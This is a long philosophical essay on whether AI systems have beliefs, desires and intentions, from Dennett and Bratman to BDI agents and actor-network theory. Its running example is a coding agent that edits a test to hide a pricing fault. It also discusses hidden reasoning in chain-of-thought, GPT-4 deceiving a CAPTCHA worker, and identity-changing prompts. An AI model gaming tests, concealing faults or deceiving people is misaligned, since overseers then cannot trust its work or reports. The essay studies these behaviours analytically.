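A woman leaves for work on 1,000 mornings, sometimes with an umbrella. A complete list of when she carries it takes 1,000 bits, one per morning. If the weather forecasts are already on file, the assumption that she wants to stay dry and believes the forecast gives a shorter description. It predicts that she carries an umbrella when the forecast is for rain, a rule that takes, say, 50 bits to write down. The rule is wrong on 30 mornings. Picking out one morning in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so listing the exceptions takes 300 bits. The rule and its exceptions together take 350 bits instead of 1,000, and the pattern is real even though she sometimes forgets. With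 95 exceptions, the total would reach 1,000 bits and nothing would be saved. A more efficient way of recording exceptions would raise that limit, but no method can save anything with a rule that is right only half the time.

More than one pattern may be real in the same data. Somebody else might predict the umbrella from the colour of the sky at eight o'clock and be wrong on 35 mornings, mostly different ones. Dennett accepted that, in the same way, if two sets of beliefs and desires predict a person about equally well, and better than any others, there may be no further fact about which set the person has. He considered this possibility negligible in practice for people, because their behaviour is so rich that rival interpretations soon fail.

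### Lecterns, lawns and lookup tables

One objection to this view is that it lets anything count as an agent. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. The lectern could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. If it is also rational, this correctly predicts that it will stay put. He replied that everybody already knew what the lectern would do and had invented the beliefs to match, so the stance added no predictive power.

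Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, turn this answer into a test. A good explanation should be accurate, apply to many situations that we can specify in advance, and be easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use, but we have no independent way to say when an apple wants to fall. "She wants coffee" is better because it leads us to expect that she will stop after several cups and start again tomorrow.

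Thermostats still narrowly pass this test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter "unity condition" that excludes them: talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanism explains. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing a desire for warmth to it adds nothing. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways and in response to different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical process covers just those cases. A coding agent might get one test suite to pass by correcting a comparison, another by installing a missing library and a third by editing the test. Such an agent also appears to meet Bennett's condition, unless researchers find one mechanism behind all three.

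The philosopher John Searle objected to the whole approach. He recalls, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), that he asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the three. Searle admired McCarthy's courage but considered the claim one of the great exaggerations made on behalf of computers. *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle's book, contrasts "I am thirsty" with "my lawn is thirsty". The first reports a state with intrinsic intentionality, meaning that it is about water regardless of what anyone else thinks. The second is a figure of speech, since the lawn only behaves as if it wanted water.

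Dennett could dismiss the thirsty lawn along with the lectern, because attributing thirst to it predicts very little. The contrast matters more for a system that the intentional stance predicts as well as it predicts people. Searle addressed that case with the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters, and hands out answers that convince Chinese speakers outside. The person understands none of the conversation, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Critics answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese. Searle believed that brains have causal powers that produce intrinsic intentionality, but he never identified those powers in enough detail for anyone to test a machine for them. The developer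 of the online shop can ignore the question, since an as-if desire to pass tests would lead to overcharged customers just as surely as a real one. The question may matter more to someone who wants to blame the agent or worries about harming it.

Another version of Searle's worry concerns only text. The words in a book mean something because an author meant something by them, and a language model's words might get their meaning the same way, since they derive from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea, then describe a difficulty for it. A model asked for a story that gives a historical figure a new name may call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". No human author has used that name for Robespierre, so the model cannot have inherited the name's reference. On the standard account, somebody who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone, so Lederman and Mahowald take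 such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. They recognise that this evidence is modest, because one could also deny that the new name refers to anybody.

Ned Block's objection, published in 1981, is the hardest to dismiss. Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Attributing beliefs and desires to the machine would predict its replies as well as it predicts an intelligent person's, even though the machine only looks them up.

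No one could build Block's machine. Even if only ten words are plausible at each point in a 100-word conversation, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett had made a similar point about brains, which are finite and fast and must therefore use some compact method of producing behaviour. So in practice, rich and flexible conversation is good evidence against a lookup table. But a definition has to cover imaginary cases too, and Block's machine counts as a believer under Dennett's definition. One can accept that result, as a determined follower of Dennett would, or conclude that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what happens inside it.

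It matters to anyone trying to catch a machine lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider a table that stores a language model's answers to a large set of questions. An outsider might classify some of the answers as strategic deception, but the table's internal workings would be the same for deceptive and honest answers, so a detector that examined those workings could not tell them apart.

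### Evidence in place of a definition

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but treats it as evidence of agency rather than a definition. He argues that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we can't explain it properly any other way, this is evidence that it really is one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Physicists believe that gravity is real, and not merely a useful way of talking, because they need it to explain what they observe. Block's machine causes less trouble on this view, because its conversation would be strong evidence that it had beliefs, but somebody who opened the cabinet and found the table could withdraw that conclusion.

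List's larger aim is a checklist for free will. A system must be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and control what it does. Control means that its goals and beliefs make the difference to its actions. List gives the example of raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The intention controls the movement if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. An experimenter could run the same check on the shop's agent. If its goal is to make the test suite pass, removing that goal should stop it from editing the test, but small changes to the file names or the wording of the error should not.

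The condition about alternatives is easier to meet than it sounds. Anyone who asks why the agent changed the test rather than the code already assumes it could have done either. List suggests that the demand for explainable AI gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable goals, since their actions would be easier to understand. He does not claim that any existing system has free will.

The comparison with gravity has a limit. Physicists can measure gravity in many independent ways and get consistent results. An engineer may need to attribute beliefs and desires to a coding agent to explain its behavior, yet find that several incompatible sets of them work about equally well. The engineer would then have evidence that the agent wants something, but little evidence about what it wants.

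### Two unknowns at once

Dennett argued in 1971 that one can't identify a person's beliefs without assuming something about their desires, and vice versa. For example, a man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if we assume he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett thought people could still identify both because evolution has shaped them to have mostly true beliefs, to want what they need, and to describe their beliefs accurately most of the time.

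Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models and find much less basis for it. Observers of an animal can usually assume that it wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody has a comparable list of wants for a language model. Saying that a model wants to reduce its errors in training is like saying that a rabbit wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which may explain how the rabbit came to be as it is but not what it wants at a given moment.

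The changed charge in the online shop already had two rival explanations. The agent could have wanted the test suite to pass or wanted the tests to be accurate, and each desire came with a matching belief. A third explanation is that the agent wants the developer's approval and believes that the developer will look only at the final message. Asking the agent helps only a little, because evolution did not shape its reports and training may have favoured explanations that people like to read. The developer's instruction doesn't settle the matter either. Dennett noted that language often makes people state desires more exactly than they have them, as when a diner asks for baked beans and hears, "Yes sir. How many?" The developer said "make the failing tests pass" but presumably wanted a shop that charges the right amount.

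A coding agent has one advantage over a chatbot. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot that contradicts itself has only produced two pieces of text, and there may be no reason to treat either as its real belief. An agent that calls a test correct and then rewrites it has done something that conflicts with what it said.

Small changes to the prompt cause further trouble. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, "You are Qwen" (a rival model), it kept up that identity under ordinary questioning. It gave up the identity only when they used strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling attempts to break its safeguards. "Pretend you are Qwen" had a different effect. They also tried elaborate fictional roles from a test of honesty, such as a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and hides a security incident from the president. In these roles, telling the model that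 it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its normal identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that "You are Qwen" probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the fictional roles did not.

A few words in a language model's prompt may change which set of beliefs best describes it, whereas a person told "you are Napoleon" does not start to believe it. The pattern within one conversation can still be real by Dennett's measure, but it may belong to the model together with that prompt, and it may not carry over to the next conversation. Some philosophers hedge with a weaker word, such as David Chalmers's "quasi-belief", for whatever an interpreter ascribes successfully.

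The design stance also becomes attractive again, because one can treat the training process as the designer, in the spirit of the historical theories of purpose, and predict that a model will repeat whatever earned rewards. The stance once seemed useless for language models because nobody had written their inner workings or could read them like a chess program. On this account, a model that edits a test may be repeating what was rewarded, without having any view about tests.

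Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting out of habit, but if it changes its approach, it may be tracking what the owner thinks. They expect that models which learned to modify tests in training mostly do so out of habit. The shop's developer could check by telling the agent in its prompt that someone will compare every test with the written pricing rules. If the agent still makes the same edit, habit is the better explanation. If it behaves differently, that would be evidence of a goal, though the warning might have triggered a different habit.

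Lederman and Mahowald doubt that facts about training can replace beliefs and desires altogether. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An account of how the training text set the model's weights would explain this correctly, but no one could use it to predict the next answer. Someone who assumes the model believes that Lu is a French history professor can predict it at once. Lederman and Mahowald keep the design stance for cases where the model goes wrong, as doctors turn to biology to explain shivering without denying that the patient has beliefs. On their view, a model can have many beliefs despite occasional mistakes, though it would have none if it contradicted itself on every subject.

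Even where the stance succeeds, the training data may explain why. Language models learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people want things, believe things and act accordingly. A model that continues such writing well will produce text that fits a belief and a desire, just as a character in a novel behaves predictably without being an agent. Dennett could reply that a pattern is real wherever it came from. This is a bigger problem for List, who treats the stance's success as evidence, because evidence is weaker when something else would have produced it anyway. Behaviour that no author supplied therefore counts most. Coding agents, for example, constantly have to deal with unexpected error messages from real test suites, and each tool call they make in response can be judged by whether it helps.

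### What each desire predicts

Comparing "wants the tests to pass" with "wants the program to work" requires holding the agent's beliefs as steady as possible. Suppose the developer's prompt includes the shop's pricing rule that orders of 50 euros or more ship for free. The agent is then very unlikely to believe that 5 euros is the right shipping charge for a 50-euro order. The two desires still lead to the same behaviour in many situations, but not all.

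| Situation | If it wants the tests to pass | If it wants the program to work |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is easier to correct than the test is to change | Corrects the code | Corrects the code |
| The fault is hard to find, and the test is easy to change | Changes the test | Keeps looking, or reports that it is stuck |
| It notices a second fault that no test covers | Leaves it alone | Corrects it or mentions it |
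| The test contradicts the pricing rule, and the code is right | Changes whichever is easier | Corrects the test |

An ordinary successful repair, as in the first row, doesn't help a developer decide which desire better describes the agent. Editing a test is not always a bad sign, because sometimes the test is wrong, as in the last row. The second and third rows are the most informative, and a developer can set up both on purpose. If an agent changed tests only when faults were hard to find, a developer could easily predict its behavior by assuming it wanted the tests to pass. One who assumed it wanted a working program would be wrong about the hard faults, where the prediction matters.

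The better description may also differ from one agent to another, and Dennett's measure can show how clear each pattern is. Suppose a tester runs four coding agents 1,000 times each, with 40 runs in each of 25 scenarios that offer a chance to cheat. As in the umbrella example, a rule takes 50 bits and each exception takes 10. A plain list of whether an agent cheated in each run takes 1,000 bits.

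| Invented agent | Runs with cheating | Better simple rule | Exceptions in 1,000 runs | Bits for rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | It won't cheat | 10 | 150 |
| B | 8% | It won't cheat | 80 | 850 |
| C | 52% | It will cheat | 480 | 4,850 |
| D | 63% | It will cheat | 370 | 3,750 |

For agents A and B, "it won't cheat" plus the exceptions is shorter than the list, so the pattern is real, and it is much clearer in A than in B. The best guess for D is that it will cheat, but that guess would be wrong more than a third of the time.

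Neither rule predicts agent C much better than a coin toss, but its behaviour may still follow a pattern. Suppose it cheated every time in 13 of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 12, which would produce its 52% cheating rate. Marking each scenario as one kind or the other takes 25 bits, so with the 50-bit rule the whole record would compress to 75 bits. What the 13 scenarios had in common would then be the best clue to what the agent wants. If they were the ones that were hardest to solve honestly, "wants the tests to pass" would predict its behaviour well.

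Agent A's 1% cheating rate fits three descriptions. The agent may want its programs to work, it may want good results by any means but believe that testers catch cheats, or its training may have removed the habit of cheating. All three may lead to the same predictions within the tester's scenarios. To separate the second from the others, the tester would need runs in which the agent has good reason to think that nobody will check.

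## Plans and intentions built into software, from 1987

Beliefs and desires often leave a person with more than one sensible option. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone can stop at either of two bookshops after work, but not both, and likes them equally well. People in this position still pick one. Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that picking one produces an intention, a state that commits the person to going to that shop and is neither a belief nor a desire.

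Bratman started from intentions about the future, whereas philosophers in Davidson's tradition usually started from what a person is doing now. Starting from present action makes it tempting to treat an intention as just a suitable belief and desire. People need intentions about the future because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. These intentions are partial plans. For example, someone can decide on Monday to spend Friday in Lisbon without yet deciding how to get to the airport.

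A person who plans on Monday to be in Lisbon on Friday then has problems to solve, such as buying a ticket. The plan also rules out options that don't fit, such as lunch with a friend at home on Friday. It is fairly stable, so a cheap fare to Rome on Wednesday is not enough reason to reconsider it, though an airline strike would be. A mere desire to see Lisbon has none of these effects, because the person can also want to see Rome and want to stay at home.

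Bratman used these roles to separate what people intend from what they only expect. In his example, one bomber pilot attacks a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy. Another attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the children in the school next door will die. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would frighten the local families into leaving. The first pilot has to reject it or find another way to kill the children. The second has no such reason to reject it, because the children's deaths are not part of his plan.

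A developer could apply the same test to the coding agent that concealed a fault by changing the expected shipping charge from 0 to 5. Suppose the developer had also asked for a table of shipping charges for the shop's help page, which would make the fault obvious. If the agent leaves out the 50-euro order to keep the fault hidden, concealment was part of its plan. If it fills in the table without trying to hide the fault, the concealment was probably a side effect.

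### Commitment as a formula

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the same year that plans do not control people's actions in this way. Engineers still took up Bratman's theory because their programs, like people, had to act before they had finished calculating. They first had to decide how long a commitment should last. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, imagine a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The first version agrees but never comes back, because it has found something better to do. The manufacturer makes it more committed, and it delivers the beer even after its owner has said "never mind". After another adjustment, it fetches the last bottle in the house, smashes it so that the delivery becomes impossible, and leaves, because its specification lets it drop impossible commitments.

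Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal like this:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is the outcome. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □¬p means that p will never be true. The agent has the goal that p will be true later, believes that p is false now, and will keep the goal at least until it believes that p is true or that p never will be. An intention to act is a persistent goal of doing the action right after believing that one is about to do it. The belief condition excludes lucky accidents, and probably also Davidson's climber, whose grip slackened before he had any such belief.

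Cohen and Levesque handle the owner who says "never mind" by adding a version in which the agent may also drop a goal when it believes the reason for it has gone. Their condition for giving up a goal would permit the robot to smash the bottle, but they also require an agent's goals to be consistent. While the robot has the goal of delivering the beer, it cannot also choose a future in which no beer arrives.

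Consistency protects the goal only as stated. If the coding agent's goal is that the original shipping test should pass, consistency rules out deleting that test, but if the goal is only that every test in the suite should pass, deleting the test achieves it.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use air-traffic control to explain why a program might need beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). The program cannot sense the whole sky at once, so it needs a store of beliefs. Its objectives can conflict, as when it has to land two aircraft a minute apart and also keep the runway as busy as possible, so it needs a record of desires. By the time it has worked out the best schedule, the wind may have changed. A program that followed decision theory would recalculate after every change and might never act in time, while a conventional program would carry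 out the old schedule regardless. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff have the program store the chosen schedule as an intention and reconsider it only now and then.

Their design keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three separate data structures, beside a queue of events. Suppose engineers had built the shop's coding agent in this way, and the first event in the queue is that the shipping test has failed. The program then goes round the following loop:

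1. An option generator reads the queue and lists what the agent could do: repair the code, or report the failure to the developer.
2. A deliberator selects from the list. Here it selects the repair.
3. The program adds the repair to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a single action at this point, the program carries it out, for example by opening the file that calculates shipping.
5. It adds whatever has happened in the meantime to the queue, such as a new message from the developer.
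6. It deletes the desires it has achieved and the intentions it has fulfilled.
7. It deletes those that have become impossible, and starts again.

No computer could run the ideal form of this loop, because it would have to work out everything that follows from the agent's beliefs. The practical version stores only simple facts about the present, and programmers write its plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of such plans. In the coding agent, "make the suite pass" might be at the bottom, "repair the shipping code" above it and "find the comparison" on top. When the program finishes the top plan, it returns to the one below.

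An engineer can pause a program like this and read its intentions from the stack, and can also read its whole library of plans. If no plan edits tests, the agent will never change an expected charge, however hard the fault is to find. Readable plans also saved work. When programmers of an air-combat simulator replaced rules written in FORTRAN with plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

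Rao and Georgeff let the programmer choose how firmly an agent keeps its commitments. A blindly committed agent ignores any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent gives up a commitment when a change in its beliefs requires it, and an open-minded agent also does so when its desires change. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they had already designed their logic so that an agent is not committed to the unwanted side effects of what it intends, as Bratman's example of the second pilot requires.

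Their largest example was OASIS, a system on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reschedule.

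### How often to reconsider

How stubbornly an agent should stick to its plans is partly a question for experiment. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulated world for this purpose. A robot acts in surroundings that change unpredictably, and experimenters can adjust both the robot and the surroundings. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version in which holes appear at random on a grid and the agent scores by reaching them before they vanish. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available.

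A "bold" agent finished each plan before making another, while a "cautious" one planned again after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better.

Some invented figures show why. A hole is 10 steps away, each step takes 1 unit of time and planning takes 2.

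| Agent | If the hole stays open | If the hole closes after 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reaches it after 12 units | Finds out after 12 units |
| Cautious | Reaches it after 30 units | Finds out after 6 units |
| Bold, but glances at the hole before each step | Reaches it after 12 units | Finds out after 5 units |

The third agent does best in both cases, provided that glancing takes no time. Rao and Georgeff likewise assumed that an agent can recognise significant changes instantly, which lets it reconsider only when they occur.

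The structure of a language-model agent makes it cautious. The harness runs the whole model again after every tool result, and the loop does not separate carrying out a plan from reconsidering it. Any boldness has to come from the model's tendency to continue with a plan already in its prompt.

### Agents and ordinary programs

By the mid-1990s, people were calling so many programs agents that computer scientists tried to define the word. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, distinguished a weak notion from a strong one. An agent in the weak sense is autonomous, meaning that it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It also communicates with people or other agents, responds to changes in good time, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In the strong sense, engineers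 also design or describe the agent in mental terms, such as belief, intention and obligation.

The coding agent fits the weak notion fairly well, except perhaps for initiative. Ferreira (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that most current agents act only when triggered by a request, a schedule or some other outside event, and adds that even a lasting intention doesn't settle when to act on it. A coding agent told to make the tests pass might notice a second fault, and the instruction doesn't specify whether to fix it at once, ask the developer or leave it until later.

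Franklin and Graesser meant their definition to exclude programs like payroll software, which normally doesn't affect its own next input and is idle between runs. A spell checker that works only on request is excluded for similar reasons, though they thought one that corrected words as a person typed might be an agent. The coding agent qualifies while it is running, since every edit can change the next test result, but between sessions it is idle like the payroll program.

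Neither definition settles whether the coding agent has intentions. OASIS is an agent in the strong sense because its programmers built it out of beliefs, desires and intentions. Nobody built a language model with a part labelled "intentions", and a developer who describes one as having them may be wrong.

### A plan in the prompt

Coding agents do write plans. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that they often produce an explicit list of steps and then follow it. For the online shop, the list might be:

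- Find out why the shipping test fails.
- Correct the shipping code.
- Run the whole suite.

In Rao and Georgeff's program, the interpreter is written to execute an entry like "correct the shipping code". In a language-model agent, the same entry is text in the prompt, and the model may or may not act on it. A developer can check whether the entry plays Bratman's three roles.

The plan seems to give the agent problems to solve. It leaves out the location of the shipping code, and the agent searches for it. But a model given only the error message might search for the same file, so to find out whether the plan prompted the search, the developer would also have to run the agent without it.

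It is harder to test whether the plan rules out options. The second item on the list excludes changing the expected charge, but this makes no difference when the fault is easy to correct, so the developer needs a fault that is hard to find. If the agent then edits the test while its plan is still to correct the code, the plan has not ruled out that option.

Testing whether the agent resists reconsideration takes two more runs. In one, the agent finds an old comment suggesting that someone reorganise the shipping files. In the other, it finds a pricing rule which shows that the test is wrong and the code is right. An agent that treats its plan as an intention should ignore the comment but reconsider after reading the rule. If it persisted in both runs, it would merely be stubborn, and if it changed course in both, the plan would not be constraining it.

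Lanham, Chen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model answer. This often changed the answer on some sets of questions but hardly ever on others, so on those the model relied little on the reasoning it had written. Tested the same way, a written plan might turn out to guide an agent through a difficult repair but have no effect on an easy one.

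A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The researchers then trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and that answer was rewarded. The models learned to take the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These models were answering questions rather than repairing programs, and newer ones may differ. Still, a coding agent that had learned to satisfy a faulty scorer could write the shop's three-item plan and change the test anyway.

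### Intentions below the text

If the written plan is unreliable, the real intention might be somewhere in the model's internal state, where nobody can read it by pausing the program and inspecting the stack. Engineers who add neural networks to belief-desire-intention systems already face this difficulty. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that learned intentions are mostly implicit and lack transparency.

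Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a model must have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act before it can be said to have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence of the first. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the board. A second program could determine from the model's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well in games starting with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, which is evidence against mere memorising.

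A model can represent a board without being disposed to pursue anything on it, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. Coding agents can break a task into parts, run tests and try again after a failure, which is naturally described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But users set the goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training, standing instructions and the user's request may conflict. Small changes of wording can also produce very different behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem.

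Some of these objections are weaker than others. An employee's goals often come from an employer, and the roles Bratman gives plans do not depend on who proposed them. A harness can save a plan in a file and put it into the next session's prompt. Sensitivity to wording is harder to answer, because an intention that disappears when somebody rephrases an error message was hardly a commitment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session might be a separate agent with its own desires, although copying an agent halfway through a task would then make it unclear whose commitment the plan was. The second is that the varied behaviour might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. This would need independent evidence, since almost any helpful-looking act can pass as an attempt to please. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational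 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that researchers have no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They propose studying behaviour and internal representations together, and try this on an agent navigating a grid.

The philosopher Iwan Williams looks for particular internal states that function as intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he lists five features of an intention. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world, can concern the near or distant future, can be detailed or vague, involves commitment, and plays a part in planning.

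One candidate comes from tasks such as continuing the list "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up". Eric Todd and colleagues found an internal pattern, which they call a function vector, that helps a model produce opposites. When they inserted the pattern while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare", so the pattern can determine which task the model performs as well as reflect it.

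The other candidate comes from poetry. Researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Claude wrote any of the second line, a pattern for "rabbit" was active inside it. That pattern made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it. This resembles a very small plan, because the goal was set early and the means were fitted to it.

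But patterns for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time and also influenced the line. Williams therefore considers commitment the weakest match. An intention settles on one option and shuts out the rest, whereas these patterns only make some words more likely. In ten runs, the model might end the line on "rabbit" seven times and on other words three times. In the abstract of the paper, on PhilPeople, Williams calls the result "mixed". Williams and others are more favourable in a joint paper, also listed there, where they argue that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists.

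In a coding agent, the choice of plan may happen outside the model, in the software that picks each word. Once that software has added "correct the shipping code" to the prompt, the prompt contains no trace of the alternatives, even if "change the test" was almost as probable. If this is commitment, it belongs to the model, the software and the prompt together.

A model may retain something of what it was about to say. In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers wrote an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model tended to call the word an accident. When the researchers had also inserted a pattern for that word into the model's earlier processing, it more often accepted the word as its own. This ability is unreliable, but a model that only reread the text would have given the same answer both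 times.

### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. They deny that language models can have such intentions, and conclude that the models' output is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

To support the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge her statement false, so her intention, rather than her listeners' more natural interpretation, fixes the meaning. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else.

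Suppose the coding agent reports, "I fixed the shipping test." "Fixed" can mean repaired or rigged. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is no fact about which of these the agent reported, and it neither lied nor told the truth. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs.

The second step is easier to dispute. They argue partly that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. This applies less well to a coding agent than to a chatbot, because the agent has opened the test, changed it and read the result. They also appeal to how models are trained. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict words does nothing else. Training explains how an ability arose, but researchers have to examine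 the trained model to find out what the ability is.

An incident from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4 gives the other side some support. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, then gave a deceptive reply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as a limited analogue of a communicative intention, since the model seems to have chosen its words for their effect on the worker. This one case proves little, because the testers had supplied the overall goal and prompted the model to write out its reasoning.

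Lederman and Mahowald accept a similar link between meaning and intention but reason in the opposite direction. They infer an intention from the apparent meaning of the model's new name for Robespierre. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are more confident that models lack such intentions, so they deny the meaning instead.

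## Agency as an effect of relations, from the 1980s

The accounts from cybernetics to planning software place agency in a single system. In the 1980s some sociologists of science, among them Michel Callon and Bruno Latour in Paris, instead started from a whole situation and asked what in it had affected the outcome. Their approach, actor-network theory, counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, whether or not it has a mind. Agency then depends on how people and things are connected, not on what any of them is like inside.

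### Scallops that refuse

*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) follows three marine researchers who wanted to save the shrinking scallop stock of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae attach themselves to collectors, netted bags that hang in the sea and keep predators out. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same.

Callon divides their campaign into four "moments". In problematisation, the researchers defined the problem so that the fishermen needed their study for future income, other scientists for knowledge, and the scallops for survival. In interessement, they tried to hold each group to its role, using collectors for the larvae, and meetings and graphs for the fishermen's representatives. In enrolment, they worked out the terms on which each group would take part, which for the larvae meant finding depths and materials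 that suited them. In mobilisation, they presented about a hundred anchored larvae as typical of all the scallops in the bay, much as a few delegates spoke for all the fishermen.

The plan collapsed in later years, when the collectors stayed empty and, one Christmas Eve, the fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the researchers had been protecting. Callon describes both events as dissent. In his account, the larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors and the fishermen disown their representatives. He chose these words to follow a rule he calls generalised symmetry, which requires an observer to describe the natural and social parts of a story in the same terms.

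The rule stops a sociologist from assuming in advance that only people mattered, but calling both failures refusals hides a difference that the researchers relied on. By Callon's own account, they responded to the failures by changing the equipment for the larvae and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen. They could give the fishermen reasons to wait, but they could only try different equipment with the larvae.

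### A door closer at work

Latour's best-known example is a door in Paris that visitors kept leaving open in winter. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) calls the transfer of a task to another person or thing "delegation". He suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Without a hinged door, anyone entering the building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild the wall. Hinges reduce that work to a push, but someone or something still has to close the door afterwards.

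| What closes the door | What the building has to provide | What visitors have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The visitors themselves | Constant reminders | Remember to close it |
| A porter | Wages and supervision every day | Nothing |
| A strong spring | Installation, then maintenance | Get through quickly, and not right behind someone else |
| A hydraulic closer | Installation, then maintenance | Push hard enough to work it |

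Latour calls the demands in the last column "prescription", a term he takes from Madeleine Akrich. The hydraulic closer stores energy from the person opening the door and uses it to close the door gently, but Latour's young nephews and his grandmother were not strong enough to get in unaided. The designer's choices therefore continue to determine who can enter, even after the designer has left.

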